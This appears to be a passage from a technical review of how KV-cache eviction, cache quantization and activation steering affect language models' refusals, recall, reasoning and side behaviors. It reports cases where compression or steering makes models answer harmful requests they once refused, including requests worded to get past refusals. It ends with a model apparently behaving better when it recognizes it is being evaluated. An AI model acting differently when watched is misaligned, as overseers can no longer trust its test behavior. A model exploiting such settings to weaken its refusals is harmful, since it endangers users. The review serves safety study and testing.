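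One method had the opposite effect. It merges entries by adding the values of evicted tokens to those of tokens that stay. With one kind of wording, LLaMA-2 answered none of 50 harmful requests with the full cache but 17 (34%) after merging. SnapKV left the rate at zero. Most of the damage came from merging in the first two layers, and a version that merges less in heads that have already merged many times brought the rate back to zero.

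A team that also tested ordinary tasks would have noticed that failure. Even with a cache twice as large, merging cut LLaMA-2's score on a question-answering test from 31.3 to 2.0. The repaired version scored 26.2.

Eviction is not reliably safe either. Ni and Lao (2026) found in *AnchorKV* that aggressive eviction made Llama-3.1-8B comply with adversarial requests more often, and more than twice as often in one test. The effect may depend on which tokens remain, because the model is more likely to comply if eviction removes the signs of harm but leaves the task recognizable, and it can't comply if the task is lost.

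Dropping tokens can also change how a model words its refusals, so a count of stock phrases may show a fall when the model is still refusing. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, and kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted by stock phrases, but a trained classifier put them at 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A human agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases where the two methods disagreed.

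Dhoka and colleagues used stock phrases to count refusals after deleting layers, so their figures could overstate the drop in refusals for the same reason. However, on a different set of 200 harmful requests, refusals fell by 4.5 percentage points whether counted by stock phrases or by the classifier.

The change in wording was just as large without a system prompt, so losing the system prompt's safety instructions did not cause it. It disappeared when the researchers removed the filler or used SnapKV.

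### Forgetting in long conversations

SnapKV works well when the question is already in the prompt, because the question's tokens help choose what to keep. In a conversation, the software often has to delete tokens before the user asks the question. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 artificial conversations in which a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts with the full cache. With 20% of the cache, SnapKV preserved 83% if it could use the question, but 1% if it couldn't. The other methods preserved none without the question.

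Zhu and colleagues divided each conversation into about 161 blocks of tokens and kept 32 in the small cache. The first and most recent tokens filled about 25 of those, leaving about 7 for H2O to choose. H2O ranked the blocks containing the fact to be recalled between 16th and 59th, so it dropped them. Recall reached 43% when the cache kept 40% of the blocks and 96.5% when it kept 80%, but keeping 80% saves little memory.

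In 99% of the failures, the model asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one, which made the failure easy to notice and correct. But *PACE* (2026) reports a less visible failure in coding sessions, where a model passed 2 of 75 checks with SnapKV and 30 with H2O. SnapKV had evicted the earlier definitions, so the model wrote well-formed Python code that used invented names.

### Effects on long reasoning

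Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so cache eviction may remove parts of the model's own argument. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) let Qwen3-8B write its reasoning with a full cache, then cut the stored reasoning to 256 tokens before the model wrote its answer. On competition math problems, the best eviction methods preserved many correct answers, but most of those answers came with an invalid or incomplete derivation. Storing every token at lower precision did much less harm.

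The evidence for ordinary use is weaker. When the model wrote its own reasoning with a cache compressed by SnapKV, its accuracy on a recent set of competition problems fell from 56.7% to 26.7%, so the damage was visible in the accuracy score. None of the correct answers with SnapKV had flawed reasoning, compared with 11.8% of those with the full cache. These figures are consistent with only 17 correct answers out of 30 for the full cache and 8 out of 30 for SnapKV.

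Eviction can also stop a model from finishing. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) deliberately evicted the entries with the largest values from Qwen3-4B's cache. The model tended to re-examine the problem endlessly, and its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 88.4% with the full cache to 14.3%, compared with 53.2% under random eviction. Attention sinks have unusually small values, so a rule that protects only the sinks can still evict the large-value entries. Reserving half of a 512-token cache for large-value entries raised SnapKV's accuracy from 64.3% to 80.5%.

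Even when a model finishes, it may write a longer answer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, used an eviction method designed for reasoning and kept 25% of the cache. On 500 math problems, the average answer length grew by 39% in one model and 79% in another. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) also found that small caches can lengthen reasoning. The extra tokens cancel part of the saving in computation, and someone who measured only accuracy and cache size would miss this.

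## Storing attention keys and values at lower precision

Software can also shrink the KV cache by keeping every token but storing each number with fewer bits, a method called *KV-cache quantization*. A cache that takes 40 GiB at 16 bits per number takes 20 GiB at 8 bits and 10 GiB at 4, plus a little for the scales that turn the stored codes back into numbers. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues explain in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that halving the cache can let the same hardware serve many more requests at once or handle longer texts. However, the lower precision means that attention uses slightly wrong keys and values.

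### How one large channel affects the others

With b bits, a stored number can take 2^b values, with 2^b − 1 equal steps between the lowest and the highest:

step = (highest − lowest) / (2^b − 1)

The software rounds each number to the nearest of these values, so the error is at most half a step.

Each position in a key or value vector is called a *channel*. Suppose channel A spans 20 units across the tokens of a prompt, and channel B, which helps the model decide whether to refuse, spans only 1. Four bits can encode 16 values, separated by 15 steps. If the channels share a scale, each step is 20/15 = 1.33 units, wider than B's whole range. If B runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and one of the 16 values is 0, every entry in B rounds to 0 and its information is lost. If B had its own scale, its steps would be 1/15 = 0.067 units.

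There are four common ways to share scales:

- *Per tensor:* all the keys in a layer share one scale, so A sets the step for B.
- *Per token:* each token's key has its own scale. This helps B little if most tokens have a large entry in A.
- *Per channel:* each channel has its own scale, which protects B.
- *Per group:* a set of channels, such as 64 neighbors, shares a scale. This protects B unless A is in the same group.

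Channels like A are called *outlier channels*. *KIVI* (2024) and *KVQuant* (2024) found that a few fixed channels in the keys have very large entries, while the values show a weaker pattern or none. Both therefore use one scale per channel for keys and one per token for values. In *KVQuant*, this lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-7B with a 3-bit cache by 3.82. However, a channel's scale may need recomputing whenever a new token arrives.

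### Measuring lost refusals

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested whether rounding the cache affects refusals. They used 11 instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, and 1,894 prompts:

- 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench
- 450 prompts from XSTest, of which 250 are harmless and 200 harmful
- 541 checkable instructions from IFEval
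- 63 prompts of their own, which ask for harmful help or private data, some with wording meant to get past refusals

The main tests rounded every key and value with one scale per token, then converted the numbers back before attention used them. The models had no system prompt, always chose the most likely next token and wrote at most 256 tokens.

The main measure was the share of the original model's refusals that turned into answers:

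refusal flip rate = refusal flips / requests the original refuses

The judge model WildGuard labeled each response. On a sample of 200, it agreed with another judge model, Llama Guard 3, 93% of the time. Two people labeled 200 responses without knowing which model or precision had produced them. They agreed with each other on 95%, and WildGuard matched their final labels on 94%. Using a trained judge avoids the problem with stock phrases that Chen and colleagues found after evicting tokens. But a 6% error rate is too high to give much confidence in flip rates of 1% or 2%.

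Xu and colleagues also recomputed four flip rates from the human labels, and each changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. But the human labels alone can't have produced all four rates, because one of them is 1.0%. A rate that low requires about 100 refusals from a single model, and 200 responses divided among four models and two precisions can't include that many.

### Fifty refusals lost and 44 gained

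The paper's main example is Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache. Perplexity rose about 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37, which would pass most checks. With the original cache, the model refused 328 of the 520 AdvBench requests. With the 4-bit cache, it answered 50 of those 328, a flip rate of 15.2%.

The total number of refusals hardly changed, however. It fell from 328 to 322, or from 63.1% to 61.9% of requests, so the rounded model must have refused 44 requests that the original answered. Rounding to 4 bits also changed which requests Mixtral-8x7B refused much more than how many it refused, with 10.6% of its refusals flipping while its refusal rate stayed at 72.7%.

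Many of Mistral's decisions were probably borderline to begin with. When Xu and colleagues added a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, the 4-bit flip rate fell to 0.59%, which is consistent with 3 flips among 512 refusals. The prompt therefore seems to have turned most of the borderline cases into firm refusals. At 2 bits, however, the same prompt raised the flip rate in four of the nine models tested.

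Yi-1.5-9B is a clearer case of a model becoming less safe. With a 3-bit cache, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while perplexity rose to 1.26 times normal.

### No single safe precision

The table gives flip rates on AdvBench for eight of the models, and perplexity as a multiple of its normal value.

| Model | Flips, 8 bits | Flips, 4 bits | Flips, 3 bits | Flips, 2 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
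|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6,900 | 10,700 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 1.09 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 1.12 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 1.02 | 1.2 |
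| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 1.10 | 3.6 |

Some models work well at 4 bits, but another of similar size breaks down, so an operator can't rely on a general rule. A perplexity check would catch most of the runs with the highest flip rates, though. At 2 bits, every model's perplexity was at least nine times normal. Kennedy and Kennedy describe 1.15 times normal as a common limit. In the runs that stayed within it, only Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Yi-1.5-9B lost more than 5% of their AdvBench refusals, all at 4 bits.

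At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B kept 98.3% of its refusals while its perplexity rose to 4.8 times normal, which seems to be the reverse pattern. But it still got worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.6%. On HarmBench, it refused more requests overall but stopped refusing 12.0% of those it had refused before.

WildGuard also classified some of Llama's garbled text as refusals. Xu and colleagues found 16 requests that Llama answered when they rounded only the keys to 3 bits, but that WildGuard counted as refused when they rounded the values too. The answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters, while the supposed refusals were garbled and averaged 76.

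At 2 bits, false refusals and unsafe answers both rose in all 11 models. Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. Yi had lost much of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, since a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more of both. Garbled text probably accounts for some of the false refusals, though.

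### Eight-bit caches in vLLM

Most serving software that rounds the cache to 8 bits uses a floating-point format called *FP8*. Some of the bits set a number's rough size and others set its value within that range, so the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the number. The E4M3 version uses three bits for the value within the range, and E5M2 uses two. vLLM's documentation describes E4M3 as a practical choice that typically reduces accuracy very little.

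Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests, 99 of which the model refused at its original precision. With keys and values stored in the 8-bit format E4M3, it no longer refused 7 of those 99 (7.1%). With E5M2, another 8-bit format, it no longer refused 30 (30.3%). They call this silent damage, but they report only refusals for this test, so the results don't show whether accuracy or perplexity would have revealed the problem.

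Later results suggest they would have. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, ran the same model with E4M3 in a newer version of vLLM. Accuracy on 500 math problems fell from 71.2% to 1.6%, and perplexity rose to 36.8 times normal. The two studies are hard to reconcile, because a model this damaged would be unlikely to keep 93% of its refusals. They used different processors and versions of vLLM, which may explain the difference.

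Phi-4 and a reasoning model built on Llama did much better in Zhang's tests, scoring about as well on the math problems with an FP8 cache as with a 16-bit one.

### Why Qwen fails so badly

The study's highest 4-bit flip rate and all of its vLLM results come from Qwen-2.5-7B, which is unusually vulnerable to 4-bit rounding, and not only in its refusals. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) found that the largest key entries in some of the model's layers are more than 250 times the median, and that simple 4-bit rounding reduced the model's multiple-choice accuracy to chance.

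The refusal results at 4 bits are odd for the same reason. The rounded model answered about 90% of AdvBench's harmful requests but refused 97.2% of XSTest's harmless ones. A working model would be unlikely to do both, so WildGuard may have been classifying nonsense. The human check is evidence against this, because its rules count nonsense as a refusal and it still found a flip rate of 90.5%.

The large entries come mostly from a constant, called a bias, that some Qwen models add to every key. According to *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), the largest bias in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights is 402. Near that value, E4M3 can store only 384, 416 and 448. If one token's entry is 403 and another's is 429, E4M3 stores both as 416.

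The constant adds the same amount to every token's attention score, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the average key before rounding doesn't change what attention computes. Zhang subtracted the average key, kept the first four tokens and the first layer at 16 bits, and rotated the keys to spread large entries across channels. With this 4-bit cache, Qwen solved 72.0% of the math problems, about the same as with a 16-bit cache.

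Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that rounding keys changes behavior more than rounding values. Rounding only Qwen's keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values flipped 0.6%. One of the schemes in vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* already stores keys with 8 bits and values with 4.

### The subspace-noise argument

Qwen's bias can't explain why Mistral's refusals changed while its perplexity stayed almost the same. Xu and colleagues propose that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal state, and that the state has only small components in those directions. Perplexity depends on the whole state, so noise from the lower precision could obscure the refusal signal while leaving most of the other information usable.

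The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the squared length of the signal divided by the average squared length of the noise. Xu and colleagues derive

SNR_safety = α × SNR_full

where α is the signal's average squared size per refusal direction, divided by its average squared size per direction overall.

Suppose a state has 1,000 dimensions and a squared length of 1,000, an average of 1 per dimension. One direction controls refusal, and the state extends 0.1 units along it, so its squared size along that direction is 0.01 and α is 0.01. If rounding adds noise with an average squared size of 0.01 in each dimension, the noise totals 10 and the full SNR is 1,000/10 = 100. Along the refusal direction, the SNR is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the noise is as large as the signal.

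### What the proofs cover

The SNR equation follows from the definitions if the noise is equally strong in every direction. It does not show that α is small for refusals in real models, and Xu and colleagues did not measure α. They suggest a value between 0.001 and 0.01 because that would explain the gap between refusals and perplexity.

A second proof concerns scales. Let R be the largest range of any channel and R_c the range of a safety-related channel c. Giving each channel its own scale removes this share of the squared rounding error in the safety-related channels:

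1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

For channels A and B, the share is 1 − 1/400, or 99.75%. The exact figure is unreliable because the proof assumes that each channel's values are spread over many steps, and B's aren't under a shared scale. Separate scales would still remove nearly all of B's error. The proof doesn't show that refusals depend on channels like B.

In the third proof, a model refuses a request when a score exceeds a threshold. If the score exceeds it by a margin m, and rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the chance that the refusal flips to compliance is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles both the rounding step and the noise. With a margin of 2, noise of 1, 2 and 4 gives flip rates of 2%, 16% and 31%. This could explain why a model's refusals change little until the cache's precision drops to a certain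 level, then fail quickly.

However, this noise model can't explain flip rates of 80% to 98%, because noise that is as likely to raise the score as to lower it never makes the chance of a flip exceed 50%. In those cases, either rounding consistently pushes the language model toward answering, or the damage is so general that the language model no longer makes a meaningful choice.

Xu and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless prompts, then measured the rounding error along it. The error along this direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's most sensitive layer as in Mistral's. The total error was also 4.5 times as large. Much of the difference therefore comes from Qwen's keys being harder to round accurately in general.

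### A diagnostic for choosing a repair

Xu and colleagues also propose a procedure for finding where a model is vulnerable and how to protect it. They say it takes about 35 minutes of processor time per model.

1. *Scan the layers.* Round one layer's cache to 3 bits, with one scale for the whole layer, and leave the others at 16 bits. Measure the flip rate on at least 50 prompts, then repeat for every layer. Rounding layer 0 alone flipped 68.8% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. In Mistral-7B the worst layer flipped 34.2%, and 12 of its 32 layers flipped more than 10%.
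2. *Compare scales.* At the most sensitive layer, measure flips again with one scale per channel. *Per-channel reduction* is 1 − (flips with one scale per channel) / (flips with one scale per layer). In Mistral, flips fell from 34.2% to 7.9%, a reduction of 77%.
3. *Choose a repair.* If the reduction is above 70% and few layers are sensitive, use one scale per group of 64 channels. If it is below 30%, keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. In other cases, combine the two.

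The table shows the repairs that Xu and colleagues report, with flip rates on AdvBench. They give no recovery rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which had only about four flips before repair.

| Model | Bits | Repair | Flips before | Flips after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
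| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |

The repairs work, but two of them use more memory than the paper states. The paper gives the overhead for Qwen as 7%, which is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. Each of those layers takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit layer, so the cache grows by 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the repaired cache averages 9.1 bits per number. Storing the whole cache at 8 bits would take less memory, and Phi's flip rate at 8 bits was only 0.6%.

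Keeping more layers at 16 bits doesn't always reduce flips. Qwen's flip rate was 0.6% with the first three layers at 16 bits but 5.8% with the first four. An engineer therefore has to test several options rather than rely on the diagnostic alone.

### How well the diagnostic predicts

Xu and colleagues report that the diagnostic identified the right kind of repair for all nine main models. But they set its thresholds using models from the same study, and the repairs for Qwen, Phi and Yi aren't the combinations the rule prescribes for their scores. None of the models had a per-channel reduction below 30%, so the rule is untested in that range.

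They also tried the procedure on OLMo-2-7B, which they hadn't used to design it. Its recommended setting, groups of 64 channels, cut the flip rate on 200 AdvBench requests from 58.0% to zero. But they had to use all 63 of their own prompts in the second step, because the 20 they normally recommend produced no flips.

The score was less accurate at predicting how much other rounding methods would help. Gemma's reduction was 100%, and the scheme from *KIVI* at 2 bits cut its flip rate from 91.8% to 2.9%. DeepSeek's reduction was 87.5%, but its flip rate fell only from 85.3% to 66.4%. The scheme did not raise the flip rate in any of the eight models tested, so part of the damage in the main results comes from using a simpler rounding method.

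Rotating the keys and values before rounding lowered Gemma's 2-bit flip rate from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen's refusals depend on its outlier channels, but Zhang's results suggest a simpler explanation. In the related model Qwen3-8B-Base, rotation increased the error in ordinary word prediction almost tenfold because it spread the keys' large constant part across all channels. Once Zhang subtracted the average key, rotation helped slightly.

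### Newer models and other behavior

The 11 models date from early 2025 or before, and results for newer models are mostly about accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 4-bit and 8-bit caches in models whose weights are also compressed. Across 35 benchmarks, the median score was 99.36% of the reference model's with the 4-bit cache and 99.52% with the 8-bit cache. Some newer designs also store fewer keys and values, so there is less to round. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights in which only 16 of 64 layers have a KV cache. Storing that cache in FP8 had no measurable effect on task scores.

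Individual answers can change even when overall accuracy barely does. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared FP8 and 16-bit caches using software whose results don't depend on how it groups requests, which removes a common source of random changes in answers. With the FP8 cache, 3.91% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.47 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues don't report a comparable control for refusals, such as how many flip between two sampled runs of the original model. They did repeat four of their tests with random sampling, and the average flip rates stayed within 5 points of the originals. For Mistral, whose losses and gains of refusals nearly cancel, that control would help show how much of the 15.2% matters to a chatbot that samples its answers.

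Refusal is also only one of the behaviors that training is meant to instill, and others may change sooner. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99.8% of its AdvBench refusals, and perplexity rose by only 6%. But the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 59.9%. Some of that drop may be noise, because the 16-bit model scored only 64.0% when Xu and colleagues reran it in a separate session.

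## Adding a steering vector to the residual stream

Steering adds a *steering vector* to the residual stream while the model runs. This changes the model's internal values on purpose, unlike rounding the cache, which adds unwanted errors. The goal is usually to shift one trait, such as brevity, and leave everything else unchanged.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced *activation addition* using GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. They recorded the model's state just before layer 6 for the words "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the "Hate" state from the "Love" state. They then gave the model the prompt "I hate you because" and added five times the difference at layer 6. The unsteered model continued the prompt by calling the reader a coward, while the steered model wrote "you're a wonderful person".

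If h is the state at some token, v is the steering vector and α is its strength, the new state is

h_new = h + αv

Subtracting "Hate" cancels much of what the two states have in common, such as belonging to a single word at the start of a text. Turner and colleagues found that such pairs preserved the model's abilities better than a single word did. They failed to find a vector that made the model speak French. To check for side effects, they added a vector for weddings, which lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings without raising it on other sentences. However, perplexity can miss changes in behavior.

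A vector from one pair of prompts depends heavily on their wording. *Contrastive activation addition*, the version that most later studies use, averages over hundreds of pairs:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the state when a question comes with an answer that shows the trait, and h⁻ is the state when the same question comes with the opposite answer.

### How one vector moves two traits

Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, and later layers compute two scores from it. The brevity score is the first number. The score for admitting uncertainty is −0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, and the model admits uncertainty if this score is above zero. The state is (3, 4), and an engineer who wants shorter answers adds α times the vector (1, 0) to it.

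| Strength α | State | Brevity | Admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (6, 4) | 6 | −0.4 |

The directions for brevity and for admitting uncertainty have a cosine similarity of −0.6, so each unit of added brevity lowers the score for admitting uncertainty by 0.6. At a strength of 3, the model no longer admits uncertainty, although the engineer only wanted shorter answers.

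Normalization can also affect traits that don't overlap with the vector. Suppose a third trait depends only on the second number, which stays at 4. At a strength of 3, the state's length grows from 5 to 7.2, so the second number's value after normalization falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

The same vector can also have a different effect at another layer, because the stream's length varies with depth. A vector of length 10 is a 20% change to a state of length 50 but a 5% change to one of length 200. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports steering strength as a share of the stream's average length. Steering worked best at 35–52% of the depth of two Llama models and a Mistral model, but at 63–70% of the depth of a Qwen model.

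The vector's length can also mislead, because it depends on how closely the averaged differences agree in direction. Equally long differences from two prompt pairs average to zero if they point in opposite directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the traits that were hardest to steer, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the resulting vector. Stretching such a vector to a standard length makes the push stronger without making its direction more reliable. Raj rescaled all vectors at a layer to the same length to make strengths comparable. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that normalizing helped vectors obtained by training but made vectors from averaged states less effective.

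### The cost in accuracy

Raj measured how far one can steer a model before it loses too much accuracy. The experiment tested seven traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Steering each trait up and down in each model gave 56 combinations.

For each steering vector, Raj chose the layer where it had the largest intended effect. Raj then chose a strength that kept the probable loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With these settings fixed, Raj checked the intended effect and the accuracy on new questions.

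| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Still passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The intended effects averaged 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Most failures came from the accuracy limits, but the results at the 1-point limit partly reflect the size of the tests. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. If a vector flipped 5% of 1,500 answers, with equal gains and losses, the lower end would still be about 1 point below zero. A vector with no real effect on accuracy could therefore easily fail, as Raj acknowledges.

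Losses were larger on tests not used to choose the steering strength. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 drops were clear individually, but the average suggests a real loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. As with deleted attention layers, multiple-choice scores did little to predict losses on written math.

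### Random vectors of equal length

To check whether any push of the same size would have done the same, Raj compared the steering vectors with three kinds of control:

- *Random vectors of equal length* test whether the size of the push explains the effect.
- *Vectors from shuffled pairs* come from the same prompts, but with the two answers swapped at random. They test whether the prompts and the procedure explain it.
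- *Random vectors of equal disruption* change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence. They test whether general disturbance explains it.

Each kind of control vector had an average effect close to zero on the intended trait, so the direction of the real vectors clearly mattered. But Raj used these controls only for the intended trait, not for the drop in math performance or the rise in perplexity. The rise in perplexity closely followed the strength of the intervention, with a rank correlation of 0.82, so random vectors of the same length might have produced much of the same increase.

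### Effects on factual answers

Steering against hallucination worked when the model chose between given answers. Raj applied the hallucination vectors unchanged to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, and the answers shifted as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction.

There is no sign that the vector made the models' free-form answers more factual. A judge model rated hallucination from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08, whether Raj steered toward hallucination or away from it. The sample was small, with 24 prompts for each of four models, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Raj also had to drop five sets of answers because Llama 3.1 didn't stop writing when steered toward hallucination.

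### Side effects on 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects much more broadly. They defined 67 behaviors, from writing concisely to disclosing uncertainty, and made a vector for each. In three Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 12 billion weights, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed the behavior they were made for. The researchers steered with each of these working vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

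A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points between the lowest and highest strengths that left the text coherent, so a moderate strength would have smaller effects. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. At least half of the tested pairs of behaviors showed no reliable side effect, although the experiment could miss effects smaller than about 0.1 points.

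Steering vectors differed greatly in how many other behaviors they changed. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected nine. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so most of them didn't come just from longer answers.

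Raj found that steering one behavior had smaller effects on others. In one experiment, every vector's length was 20% of the residual stream's. Steering one trait changed the probability of choosing an answer that showed another trait by an average of 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the layer. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Raj's traits had less in common than many of Ong and colleagues' behaviors, and a choice between two answers can show less change.

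### Whether overlap predicts side effects

The overlap between two directions determines the side effect exactly in the two-number example, but predicts it much less well in real models. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% with the best of several variants. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Steering the smaller Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

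Raj reports a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's trait. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04. A low cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a small effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for personas such as a skeptic could rival a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy, although their cosine similarity with it was below 0.17.

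Overlap seems to predict effects on refusal better, at least in some tests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the models they studied. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal direction with vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness. In five of six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed the rate of unsafe answers. But Ong and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction didn't predict steering's effect on refusal in their models.

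Both results could be right. Judging by their statistics, Li and colleagues seem to have tested only about nine vectors per model, and the 85% figure comes from harmful requests worded to get past refusals. Ong and colleagues used many more vectors and mostly ordinary prompts. An engineer can treat a large overlap with the refusal direction as a warning, but a small overlap doesn't justify skipping a refusal test.

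Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that follows the vector's effect through the model. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at the steered layer affects the model's state four or five blocks later, and how that later state relates to each behavior. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, their forecasts of whether a behavior would increase or decrease were right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

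### Refusals and false refusals

Steering often has little effect on refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. Li and colleagues found changes of less than 15 percentage points in most cases. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models toward corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking, the last of which is not a harmless goal. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests, averaged over the three traits.

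| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 1.0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +8.0 |
| 1.5 | +2.0 | +5.2 | +24.4 |

A steering strength that is safe for one model can damage refusals in another, and the same is true of the number of bits in a rounded cache. Steering also did more harm when requests were worded to get past refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that even vectors for a harmless goal such as JSON formatting weakened refusals.

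Steering mostly had little effect on false refusals. When Li and Kasneci steered toward or away from corrigibility at a strength of 1, the two Qwen models' false refusal rates on XSTest's harmless prompts changed by at most 1.2 points. Llama's rate changed by up to 6 points, rising with steering away from corrigibility and falling with steering toward it. Li and colleagues steered Qwen models more strongly and found larger changes, including a sharp rise in false refusals from a vector about political opinions.

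In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to reduce false refusals and hallucinations. The models largely kept their general abilities and related behaviors on familiar inputs, but the related behaviors consistently deteriorated when the inputs changed. Ordinary checks could therefore make a steered model look safer than it was.

### Steering during a developer's alignment tests

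Developers also use steering to test their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a detailed pre-release alignment assessment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses one part of it, in which Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become increasingly aware of being evaluated. The researchers used steering to study this awareness. If a model behaves well partly because it recognizes a test, weakening that recognition might show how it would behave otherwise.

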